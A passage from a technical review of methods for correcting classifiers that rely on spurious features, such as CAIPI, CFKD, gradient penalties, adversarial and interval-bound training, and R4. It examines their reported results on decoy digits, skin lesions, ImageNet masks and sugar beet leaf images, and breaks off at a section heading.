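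Slany and colleagues give two plausible reasons for the lack of benefit. The tasks were easy and contained no planted confounder, so ordinary active learning left little to correct. The copies also differed from the test images, in which the object is usually near the centre. Their overlap measure was also flawed because it gave a score of zero to explanations that highlighted everything except the object, although a person could easily see the object's correct outline in them.

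### When extra copies help, and when they don't

Slany's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), generalises CAIPI by dividing it into four replaceable parts for predicting, explaining, collecting the person's feedback and generating the copies. It also shows that more copies are not always better.

The analysis concerns random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the answer. A known upper bound on a forest's error is $\rho(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $s$ measures how accurate the individual trees are and $\rho$ how similar they are. Altered copies never make a tree less likely to use the relevant features. But they repeat the same relevant values, so they don't make the trees more varied, and they raise accuracy only if the copied example resembles the rest of the data. Copies of an unusual example may therefore not improve the forest as a whole. An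 unlimited number of copies would outweigh the original data.

Slany derived a filter from this result. The program makes five copies of a corrected example if the example's median distance from the others is below a threshold, and none otherwise. Slany tested the filter on four data tables covering credit, income, diabetes and heart disease, and assigned the labels by formula so that the relevant columns were known. On the heart disease data, the model missed 11.4% of positive cases without copies, 7.8% with five copies and 6.8% with the filter. On the credit data, the false positive rates were 7.2%, 8.4% and 6.7%, respectively.

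The evidence for the filter is less convincing than the theoretical point. The measured differences are small compared with the variation between the five repetitions, which had standard deviations of five points or more. Slany also tried ten thresholds on each dataset and chose the best. On the income data, the error rates with the filter were identical to those without copies, which suggests that the filter blocked almost all the copies.

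A table column is much easier to alter than part of a photograph. One of Slany's variants, FairCAIPI, treats a person's sex as irrelevant to credit risk. When an attribution shows that sex influenced a prediction, the program adds a copy of the example with that column randomised. After 100 rounds, the gap between women and men in the share rated a good risk had fallen from 8.9 to 4.5 percentage points, and accuracy had risen from 73% to 76%. A standard alternative, which reweights the training examples, closed this gap. But it widened the gap among people who really were good risks from 5.1 to 12.4 points, while FairCAIPI narrowed it to 3.0. Slany ran this experiment once, with 300 test cases, so the gain in accuracy in particular may be luck.

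Altered copies are harder to make for images. In a task that separates handwritten ones from sevens, the relevant region of a seven is its crossbar. If the program cuts out the crossbar and rotates it, the copy looks like a one but is still labeled "seven". Slany instead uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it with some random variation. This produces a new seven that resembles the original, and the program then blacks out everything outside the relevant region.

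Accuracy was 98.6% without copies and 98.4% with five copies. The share of sevens with a correct explanation rose from 0.3% to 8.4%, but for ones it fell from 77.7% to 58.6%. Slany interprets this as the model becoming more balanced, because it had previously recognised ones and called everything else a seven. That may be right, but the explanations were still wrong for more than 90% of sevens.

The thesis also describes "catastrophic feedback forgetting", the opposite problem to adding too many copies, where a person's corrections carry too little weight in the training data to affect later predictions. Slany proposes storing the feedback as logical rules and combining them with the model's predictions.

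### Raising an attribution as well as lowering it

With CAIPI, people can only object that a feature should not count, but they may instead think it should count for more or have the opposite effect. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, covered these cases by changing the target as well as the feature in the copies.

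The method starts from occlusion, a simple attribution that measures how much the output changes when a feature is set to a background value, such as its average. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the example and $f(x')$ is its output for a copy with feature $i$ set to the background value, the attribution is $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the correct target for the example is $y$ and an expert says the attribution should be $R$. The model then has to output $y - R$ for the altered copy, so the program adds the copy to the training data with that target.

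For example, suppose a house of 120 square metres costs 300,000 euros, and the average size is 100 square metres. An expert judges that the additional space accounts for 40,000 euros of the price. The program adds a copy of the house, with the size changed to 100 square metres and the price to 260,000 euros. In a linear model, the pair fixes the weight of size at 2,000 euros per square metre. If the expert had said size was irrelevant, $R$ would be zero and the copy would keep the original price, as in CAIPI.

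For classification, the target has to be a class, so the attribution can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose an expert on the Titanic disaster gives a woman's sex full credit for her survival. The copy then changes her sex to male and her label to "died". This is a counterfactual edit, which changes an example so that its correct label changes too, whereas CAIPI's counterexamples always keep the label.

Michiels and colleagues first tested the new method on linear data with five features. Correcting one complete explanation reduced the error to zero. CAIPI became steadily worse, but the simulated expert had declared the least important feature irrelevant even though it had a real effect, so the result shows the harm of a false correction more than a fault in CAIPI. In a fairer test with a logistic model, only features with an attribution of zero counted as irrelevant, and the new method still did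 clearly better than CAIPI. Some of its copies changed class, and such copies give a classifier more information about where the boundary lies.

Michiels and colleagues also predicted house prices in Boston with a set of ten decision trees. Another such model, trained on all the data, supplied both the target prices and the correct attributions. The new method more than doubled sample efficiency compared with CAIPI, which did worse than training without explanations. Corrections based on SHAP, a popular attribution that averages a feature's effect over many orderings of the features, helped less than those based on occlusion. A SHAP value doesn't determine what the output should be for any single altered copy, so Michiels and colleagues had to add assumptions that may be false.

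For the Titanic data, they acted as the experts and turned the phrase "women and children first" into attributions. Even this rough knowledge improved accuracy more than CAIPI did. They acknowledge that correcting attributions might take an expert longer than labelling additional examples, but they did not measure the time. Judging how much a feature should count is also harder than judging that it should not count at all. For a plain confounder, the additional effort does not help, because the right attribution is zero and the two methods are the same.

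### Image pairs made by a generative model

A generative model can produce natural-looking replacements and also identify what needs replacing. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (October 2025), Bender, Delzer and colleagues use one to create pairs of images for a "teacher" to judge. The teacher can be a person or a program and never marks any pixels. They call the method counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

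Take a classifier that should detect smiles but relies on a copyright tag, and a photograph of a smiling person. The procedure has these steps:

1. A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, alters the photograph until the classifier's answer changes to "not smiling".
2. The teacher compares the two versions and decides whether the smile has gone.
3. If the smile is still there and only the tag has changed, the classifier used the wrong feature. The program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, "smiling".
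4. If the smile has gone, the classifier was right to change its answer, and the program discards the image. (Another passage of the paper has the program add it with the new label.)
5. After a pass through the dataset, the program retrains the classifier and starts again.

The images from step 3 are counterexamples, like CAIPI's copies, but the program searches for whatever change affects the classifier's answer, so nobody has to know the confounder in advance. Some confounders, such as an object's size or the absence of a feature, are also hard to show in a heat map but easy to see in a pair of images.

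A validation set with the same confounder would be misleading for choosing the best classifier, so Bender and colleagues alter the validation images too. They choose the classifier from the round in which the teacher most often finds that the right feature has changed.

They tested CFKD on five datasets:

- In Squares, the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is the confounder.
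- Smiling consists of portraits with an added copyright tag, which is more or less opaque depending on the expression.
- Blond uses the same collection of portraits to identify blond hair, with sex as the confounder.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue samples that may show cancer. The confounder is the hospital, whose scanner and stains affect the image.
- Follicles has 1,507 images of rat ovaries. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their cell layers, but growing follicles are usually larger. Only 117 images show small growing follicles.

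The first four used a training set of 1,000 images with a strong correlation between confounder and label (0.96 on the paper's scale). The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and confounder, a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy. "Worst-group training" is the method of Sagawa and colleagues. "Last-layer retraining" adjusts only the final layer, using data balanced across groups. The internal gradient penalty acts on features inside the network instead of on pixels.

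| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Worst-group training | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Internal gradient penalty | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on four of the five datasets. It also worked when the confounder and the label always occurred together, a case where methods that rebalance groups fail. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods received perfect group labels, which CFKD did not need.

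But CFKD had a large advantage of its own, because the teacher in most of the experiments was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a classifier could use it directly. The oracle stands in for a careful person, so the table is best read as showing what CFKD could achieve with nearly perfect judgements.

Bender and colleagues compared different teachers only on Squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6 and a single round. The classifier improved with a human teacher and with a program that checked whether the changes fell mostly inside a mask of the relevant region (here 1 for relevant pixels and −1 for the rest). The oracle worked best, and a teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

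The random teacher alone doesn't establish their conclusion that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images, because it also adds images with false labels, which would damage any classifier. Better evidence comes from a method that varies the training images with the same diffusion model but without a teacher. It raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1% on Smiling and from 51.1% to 54.9% on Squares, and made no difference on the other three datasets. The random teacher does show that bad judgements are harmful. How many mistakes CFKD can tolerate is still unknown, and this matters because people will find tissue samples much harder to judge than squares.

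The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. Bender and colleagues replaced their generator with three older ones, and none improved accuracy on Camelyon17. One matched the newer generator on Smiling, with 79.4%, but brought no improvement on Squares. Some generators tend to change few pixels, so they may never alter a confounder that fills the background. Others fail to change the classifier's prediction or keep producing the same kind of change.

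The gains were also smaller for a stronger starting model. On Camelyon17, CFKD added 23 points to a network trained from scratch. With UNI, a large model already trained on tissue images, it added 4.6 points (from 70.6% to 75.2%) when only an added final layer was trained, and 2.7 points when the whole model was fine-tuned.

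## Training against changes to marked features: where the two routes meet

CAIPI makes its altered copies once, when someone corrects an example. Perturbation training instead makes new changes to the marked features throughout training and requires the model to keep its answer. In the simplest models, this is exactly equivalent to a gradient penalty, although it resembles an extension of the data route. Perturbation training and the gradient penalty differ when the changes are large and the model is nonlinear.

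### Noise on a marked feature as a gradient penalty

Take a linear model with two features, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, and suppose someone has marked feature 2 as irrelevant. Training adds a random number $\epsilon$, with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, to that feature. If the model's error on the original example is $r = f(x) - y$, its error on the altered example is $r + w_2\epsilon$. The expected squared loss is then

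$$E[(r + w_2\epsilon)^2] = r^2 + 2rw_2E[\epsilon] + w_2^2E[\epsilon^2] = r^2 + s^2w_2^2$$

The middle term disappears because the noise averages to zero. The input gradient for feature 2 is $w_2$, so the noise adds a penalty on the squared gradient, with a weight of $s^2$. For example, if $w_2$ is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss rises by 0.25 × 4, or 1.

Statisticians have long known that noise on every feature penalises all the squared weights in the same way. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, also analysed logistic models, where the match between noise and the penalty is no longer exact. Under their approximation, noise on one marked feature adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2w_2^2\,p(1-p)$ to the loss for each example, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

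This differs from the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which for the same model is $w_2^2(1-2p)^2$. Because $4p(1-p) + (1-2p)^2 = 1$, one factor grows as the other shrinks. At $p$ = 0.5, the penalty on log-probabilities vanishes and noise has its greatest effect. For a confident prediction of 0.953, the noise factor is 0.045 and the penalty factor is 0.82. This may be one reason to combine the two methods.

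Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the link to neural networks by assuming that the noise is small. Writing $f'$ and $f''$ for the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the marked feature, the expected squared loss is approximately

$$(f-y)^2 + s^2\left[(f')^2 + (f-y)f''\right]$$

(Bishop's paper prints an extra factor of ½ before the last term, apparently a slip that does not affect the argument.) The first part in the square brackets is the gradient penalty. The second involves curvature, and Bishop shows that it vanishes at the best solution, where the model's output equals the average target for each input. Reaching that solution requires plenty of data and a flexible network. Before training reaches it, noise and a gradient penalty can change the model in different ways.

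A worst-case change has a different effect from random noise. If feature 2 can move by up to $\kappa$ in either direction, the linear model's largest possible error is $|r| + \kappa|w_2|$. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that, for a whole dataset, guarding against the worst bounded disturbance of each feature is the same as adding a penalty on the absolute weights. This is the L1 penalty from Teso and Kersting's experiment, so it can set a feature's weight to exactly zero.

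### A zero gradient at every training example

Suppose the right answer depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is a whole number in every training example. A network might learn the function

$$f(x) = x_1 + \sin^2(\pi x_2)$$

The second part and its slope are both zero at whole numbers, so the network fits every training example perfectly and incurs no gradient penalty, however large the penalty's weight. But moving an example from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) changes the output from 0 to 1, which also changes the prediction if outputs above 0.5 mean class 1. With $x_2$ on the vertical axis, the decision boundary is vertical at the height of each training example and curves to the left in between.

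Small noise hardly helps, because both terms in Bishop's approximation are zero at the training examples. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 reaches the bend and adds about 0.29 to the expected squared loss. A search over changes of up to 0.5 finds the point where the error is 1. So the equivalence no longer holds once the changes are large compared with the distance over which the model bends.

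Heo and colleagues produced the same effect with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was nearly vertical at the training points but curved overall. Strong weight decay straightened it. Training against worst-case changes gave an almost straight boundary without weight decay.

### Three ways to approximate the worst case

Heo and colleagues train on the following objective, where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $m$ is the mask (1 for irrelevant) and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature:

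$$\text{loss} = \ell(x) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell(x + m \odot \epsilon)$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, is the loss after the most damaging change to the marked features. Each marked feature can move by at most $\kappa$, and the unmarked features stay fixed. Finding that maximum loss exactly is generally impractical in a deep network, so they tried three substitutes.

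The method that takes the least compute adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several draws. It is easy to run, but it trains the model against typical changes to those features instead of the worst one.

The second is adversarial search, using projected gradient descent. The program computes how the loss depends on the marked features, moves them a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any value that has left the allowed range back into it. It repeats this seven times. The resulting change is damaging but may not be the worst possible, since the search can get stuck at a local maximum.

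The third, interval bound propagation, gives each marked feature a range of values, such as 0 to 2, instead of searching for a particular change. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each unit in the network could take. Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, no change within the allowed range can alter the prediction.

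The ranges that provide this guarantee are often too wide. Consider a network with two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and output $h_1 - h_2$. If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, the output is always 1. But the method gives $h_1$ a range of 1 to 3 and $h_2$ a range of 0 to 2, and because it treats them as independent, it gives the output a range of −1 to 3. It would penalise this network for relying on $x_2$ even though the output doesn't depend on $x_2$ in this range. The excess width builds up with each layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

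They also added the gradient penalty to the second and third methods. On the skin-lesion images, training with adversarial search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long. Adding the gradient penalty raised these figures to 7.0 and 3.5.

### What the theorems assume

The theoretical case for robust training rests on two theorems about Gaussian processes, statistical models that assign probabilities to whole functions. The setting has two input features, the second of which is irrelevant. The same ratio $\alpha/\beta$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above) controls how quickly the functions can vary with each feature.

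The first theorem covers gradient penalties. It assumes that the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training example, and gives a lower bound on how much the output still changes when that feature moves. The bound is proportional to the size of the move and to $\alpha/\beta$. This means that a zero gradient at the training examples limits the model's dependence on the irrelevant feature elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. Since the smoothing applies to both features, it can also prevent the model from learning fine detail in the relevant one.

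The second theorem gives an upper bound on the change after robust training:

$$|\text{change in output}| \le 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

$C$ is the largest distance, along the irrelevant feature, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the model has a low loss. The other two quantities are the largest distance to a training example and the largest output. Better robust training makes $C$ smaller, so the bound can shrink without extra smoothing.

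The contrast is plausible, and the experiment with the curved boundary supports it, but the theorems are weaker than they first appear. The proof of the first assumes that the move is much smaller than the distance to every training example, so it covers small steps far from the data rather than swapping the decoy in a training image. The second theorem also contains $\alpha/\beta$, so smoothing reduces the change under robust training as well. More importantly, the second theorem shows that robust training works if it has kept the loss low nearly everywhere, but not that adversarial search or interval bounds will achieve a small $C$.

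Heo and colleagues prove a related result for networks with one hidden layer. If the gradients for the marked features are zero at the training examples, moving away from those examples changes the output by at most an amount that grows with the size of the move and the sum of the squared parameters. Weight decay is therefore sufficient to control the change, but the proof does not show that a network without weight decay must be sensitive.

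### A confounder with many copies

Robust training also has a weakness when many features carry the same confounder, as the pixels in a large decoy do. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model that predicts $y$ from $D$ confounders and one relevant feature. Each confounder equals $y$ in the training data. The relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$, so $K$ is its precision.

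Suppose training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each confounder. The model then has $D$ measurements of $y$ with precision 1 and one with precision $K$. The best way to average noisy measurements is to weight each by its precision, so each confounder gets a weight of $1/(D+K)$ and the relevant feature gets $K/(D+K)$. The confounders' combined share is

$$\frac{D}{D+K}$$

If $K$ is 10, the confounders together receive 50% of the weight. If $K$ is 392, half the pixels in a 28-by-28 image, they receive 97.5%. The noise obscures any single copy but averages out over hundreds of them.

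The example depends heavily on the type of noise. The proof fixes the variance at 1 "without loss of generality", but with variance $s^2$ the share becomes $D/(D + Ks^2)$. Reducing it to 50% with 392 confounders would take a standard deviation of about 6.3, more than six times the full range of pixels on a scale of 0 to 1. The example also requires the noise to be independent for each pixel. If all the copies move together, as they do when CAIPI changes the shade of a whole square, they count as one measurement with precision 1, and their share is 1/11, or about 9%, however many there are.

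As derived earlier, noise with variance 1 is the same as a gradient penalty with weight 1 in a linear model, so the penalty is diluted just as much. The penalty's only advantage is that developers can raise its weight without making the images absurd. With a weight of 1,000, the share of 392 confounders falls to 3.8%.

The calculation also does not apply to worst-case changes. The worst change moves all the copies in the same direction, so its effect depends on their total weight, not their number. With squared loss and $K$ = 10, guarding against the exact worst case removes the confounders completely once each can move by more than about 0.4. Heo and colleagues argue that the worst case is hard to find when there are many marked features. That may well be true of deep networks, but it is a separate claim, and the evidence for it comes from their experiments.

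### Masks for ImageNet

One of those experiments uses Salient ImageNet (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which adds masks to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Drawing masks by hand for so many images would be very expensive, so Singla and Feizi asked people to judge the units of a neural network instead.

They used a network trained to withstand adversarial changes, because its units tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the prediction. Five crowd workers looked at the five images that activated each unit most strongly, along with heat maps, and decided by majority whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They then used the approved units' heat maps as masks for many more images.

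The first version covered 232 classes and 52,521 images. Workers judged 160 of its 1,160 pairs of class and unit to be spurious, meaning that the feature often accompanies the object but isn't part of it. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the collection to all 1,000 classes and more than a million images, and found at least one spurious feature in 357 classes. The same feature can be spurious in one class and essential in another. Mountains, for example, are background for the Alpine ibex but part of the definition of a valley. The method may miss confounders that have no location in the image, such as a person's sex.

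Singla and colleagues mark relevant regions with high values, the opposite of the usual convention here. To test a model, they add noise outside the relevant region and record its "core accuracy", then add noise inside the region and record its "spurious accuracy". A model that withstands any noise would score well on both, so they also compute relative core sensitivity:

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{C - S}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{C + S}{2}$$

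$C$ and $S$ are the core and spurious accuracies, and the denominator is the largest possible gap between them given their average. A model with accuracies of 52% and 12% has an average of 32%, so the gap could be at most 64 points. Its actual gap is 40 points, which gives an RCS of about 0.62.

They had also combined noise with a gradient penalty before Heo and colleagues did. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, had a core accuracy of 52.0% when trained on labels alone. Noise on the irrelevant regions raised this to 59.2%, a gradient penalty to 54.4%, and both together to 63.9%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The test favours noise training because it uses the same kind of noise. The noise-only result also varied by more than six points between runs. Still, the combination did best, and on far more images than most tests of corrections use.

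### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues compared nine methods. They used their harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half the image. The plant images show leaves whose background serves as a shortcut, and about half the benign skin lesions have a coloured patch beside them. For Salient ImageNet, they used about 600 images from six classes and a network already trained on ImageNet. "Worst-group training" is again the method of Sagawa and colleagues. CDEP penalises a different kind of attribution.

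In each cell, the first number is average accuracy in per cent. The second is worst-group accuracy or, for Salient ImageNet, RCS multiplied by 100.

| Method | Decoy digits | Skin lesions | Plants | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 / 10.5 | 77.3 / 55.9 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| Worst-group training | 64.1 / 28.1 | 66.6 / 58.5 | 74.2 / 58.0 | – |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
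| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 73.4 / 60.9 | 67.9 / 54.2 | – |
| Random noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 | 76.3 / 64.5 | – |
| Adversarial search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 78.7 / 64.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 75.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 73.8 | – |
| Search + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.6 / 67.5 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 94.6 / 65.0 |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 78.4 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.1 | – |

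The decoy digits show by far the largest gain from combining methods. The gradient penalty alone reached 72.5% and adversarial search 67.6%, but together they reached 96.9%. The combination may have done better because it kept both the gradient on the decoy and its ratio to the gradient on the digit low. The penalty alone made the model insensitive to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit, so the decoy's gradient was still 26% as large as the digit's. With interval bounds the ratio was only 5%, but the decoy's gradient was thousands of times larger than with the penalty.

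The exact size of the gain is less certain. In a separate test of settings, the best result for the gradient penalty was 64.1% on average and 28.1% on the worst digit. The main results give the same figures for worst-group training, so one set may be a copying error. The combination needs a reasonable setting for each part. Its accuracy fell to 75.5% with a tiny gradient penalty and to 58.5% when the marked pixels could change by only 0.1.

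Combining methods doesn't always help. On the plant dataset, adversarial search did slightly better alone than with the gradient penalty. In a small vision transformer trained on the decoy digits, adding a penalty on attention maps to adversarial search barely changed average accuracy (64.6% without the penalty and 63.1% with it).

On the plant data, training against worst-case changes with adversarial search raised worst-group accuracy by about 24 points, which is good evidence for the approach. But the test images had a uniform background, so any method that made the model rely less on the background would have done well. When Heo and colleagues added very strong noise to the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for training on labels only, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for adversarial search combined with the penalty.

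On the skin lesions, the differences between the better methods are small compared with the variation across three runs. Looking only at worst-group accuracy would also miss a drop in accuracy on cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining search with the penalty gave 69.6% on those benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers. For a screening tool, missing more cancers could easily outweigh the improvement on benign lesions.

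High accuracy on benign lesions with a patch can also be misleading. The model trained with adversarial search scored 99.0% on these images, but only 62.2% after Heo and colleagues replaced the patches with skin-like colour. The model trained with interval bounds fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. Both models evidently still used the patch to some extent, although their accuracy after the replacement varied by more than 16 points between runs.

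The Salient ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Search and the gradient penalty together raised RCS from 47.9 to 65.0 and lowered accuracy by about two points, while the penalty alone lowered it by eight. But the test set was only a quarter of 600 images, or about 150, so each image accounts for two-thirds of a point of accuracy.

### R4: a small gradient across a whole neighbourhood

In June 2025, Ghitu and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy for the curved boundary. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient that the marked features have anywhere near the training example:

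$$\text{loss} = \ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \left\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \right\|$$

In the earlier example with $\sin^2(\pi x_2)$, the gradient is zero at every whole number but reaches $\pi$ a quarter of the way to the next. R4 would therefore penalise that function if the neighbourhood extended even slightly beyond the training example.

If the gradient for the marked features never exceeds $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, moving them a distance $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser bound, $\delta\epsilon(1 + \epsilon/2)$, by wrongly claiming that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative. For example, the slope of $\sin(100x)/100$ never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The guarantee still holds because the simpler bound doesn't depend on that claim. Their argument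 that R4 controls curvature which Heo's combination misses is wrong, because interval bounds already limit the output across the whole neighbourhood, including any effect of curvature. They also compare the methods in a linear model, where looking at a neighbourhood can't make a difference because the gradient is the same everywhere.

R4 has three variants, which parallel those of Heo and colleagues:

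- Rand-R4 tries random changes to the marked features and keeps the largest result.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change step by step.
- Cert-R4 uses interval bounds to calculate a range that must contain every possible gradient. It applies them to both the forward pass, which computes the output, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

The printed formulas for the variants measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original example, not how large the gradient is. Under these formulas, a linear model could rely entirely on the confounder without penalty, so the software presumably penalises the gradient's size as well.

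The next table gives worst-group accuracy. The decoy digits here are the original kind with a small square in one corner, and the decoy skin images have a similar coloured square. In the decoy film reviews, the word "spielberg" begins every positive training review and "jonah" every negative one.

| Method | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Decoy reviews | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
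| Labels only | 22.4% | 48.4% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Intervals + gradient penalty | 88.1% | 70.1% | – | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 70.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 78.1% | – | 71.5% | 82.3% |

A version of R4 came first on every dataset, but not always the same version. Rand-R4 was best on the skin lesions and close to the plain gradient penalty on the plants, where its results varied by 29 points between runs. On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 raised RCS from 48.5 to 68.5 while accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

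Comparisons between the two papers are unreliable. Interval bounds combined with a gradient penalty scored 88.1% on the worst digit here, but 95.0% on Heo's version, which was supposed to be harder. The networks and settings evidently matter about as much as the choice of method.

Ghitu and colleagues also report that R4 works with masks on only 20% of the training examples. On the decoy digits, Cert-R4's worst-group accuracy stayed almost constant as they removed masks, and collapsed only when none were left. Accuracy fell somewhat with Rand-R4 and Adv-R4, and quickly with the gradient penalty and interval bounds.

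Part of this contrast comes from the design of the experiment. In a first attempt, the researchers left weight decay unchanged, and the number of masks hardly affected accuracy for any method that used weight decay. They then reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, so the older methods lost smoothing and masks at the same time. Cert-R4 used no weight decay on this dataset, and its results are the clearest evidence that a few masks can be enough. For the other methods, the first attempt suggests that weight decay produced much of the benefit credited to the masks, which fits Heo's argument about smoothing.

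The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also suppressed relevant features. Moving the masks also hurt, but shrinking them had little effect on R4. An annotator who is unsure where a confounder ends should probably mark too little rather than too much.

Cert-R4, the most accurate variant in most tests, is also the hardest to scale. Its result on the decoy digits came from a network with a single hidden layer, and accuracy dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the network's size without retuning the method. They report no Cert-R4 results for their two larger models, the image network ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, both small by current standards. They did test Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 on those models, but these variants only sample or search the neighbourhood, so they cannot guarantee that the gradient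 is small throughout it.

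## Plant scientists correct a leaf disease classifier

The leaf images in Heo and colleagues' comparison come from an earlier study in which a biologist, rather than a program, judged what the model was doing wrong. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect a sugar beet disease. The networks relied on the material around the leaf, so the researchers retrained them with a version of the gradient penalty.

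### Leaf discs on agar

Cercospora leaf spot is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. The researchers sprayed plants with spores of the fungus that causes it, and 9, 14 or 19 days later they cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves. They placed each disc on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed it daily for five days. The healthy controls came from untreated plants. The dataset has 2,410 images, 504 of healthy leaves and 1,906 of inoculated ones. Only about half of the inoculated leaves had visible spots, and in ordinary colour the others can look healthy even to an expert.

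A hyperspectral camera recorded wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, so each pixel holds a detailed spectrum that extends beyond visible light. The researchers made ordinary colour images by keeping three of those wavelengths. They used VGG-16, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, for the colour images and trained a network from scratch for the hyperspectral ones. The second network's filters span wavelengths as well as positions in the image.

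Because a disc can appear in five images, they put all the images of each disc in either the training data or the test data. It is unclear, though, how many independent healthy leaves there were. The paper mentions 18 untreated discs, which would make 90 images at five each, not 504.

Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. A network that always predicted "inoculated" would be right on 79% of the images but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The colour network reached 89% and the hyperspectral network 99%.

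### Signs of a shortcut

A score of 99% was suspicious because half of the diseased leaves have no visible symptoms. The researchers computed Grad-CAM heat maps for the test images and used a clustering program to group similar maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done.

The hyperspectral network's heat maps were bright over large areas of tissue for healthy leaves, but over the agar for inoculated leaves, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The researchers compared the agar's spectra and found that it reflected light differently under healthy and inoculated discs. This is better evidence than the heat maps alone because it shows that the agar carried information about the label. The difference may come from the disease or from how the samples were prepared, but either way it would be missing from a leaf in a field.

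The colour network's maps highlighted the spots when there were any, but often highlighted the background for healthy leaves and for inoculated leaves without spots.

### One judgement and a mask for every image

After seeing the predictions and heat maps, a plant biologist decided that the background is always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers then made a mask for each image that marked leaf tissue as 0 and everything else as 1. Nobody corrected explanations one at a time, and the preprint, *Right for the Wrong Scientific Reasons* (2020), describes the expert as simulated, with the areas fixed before training. In ml-research's *XIL*, the team's published code, the correction consists of a mask setting and a penalty weight in the command that retrains the network.

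The human feedback in the experiment is a single rule, apparently from one person. (The 106 people who answered the paper's separate questionnaire on trust did not correct any models.) One sentence from an expert replaced thousands of individual judgements, but this worked only because one simple definition of the wrong region applied to every image. The study provides no evidence about how well scientists can correct varied explanations, or how many corrections they would need to make.

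Marking wrong regions rather than right ones also suited the biologist's knowledge, because even an expert can't point to the tissue that should count in an inoculated leaf without symptoms.

### Moving the penalty to the last convolutional layer

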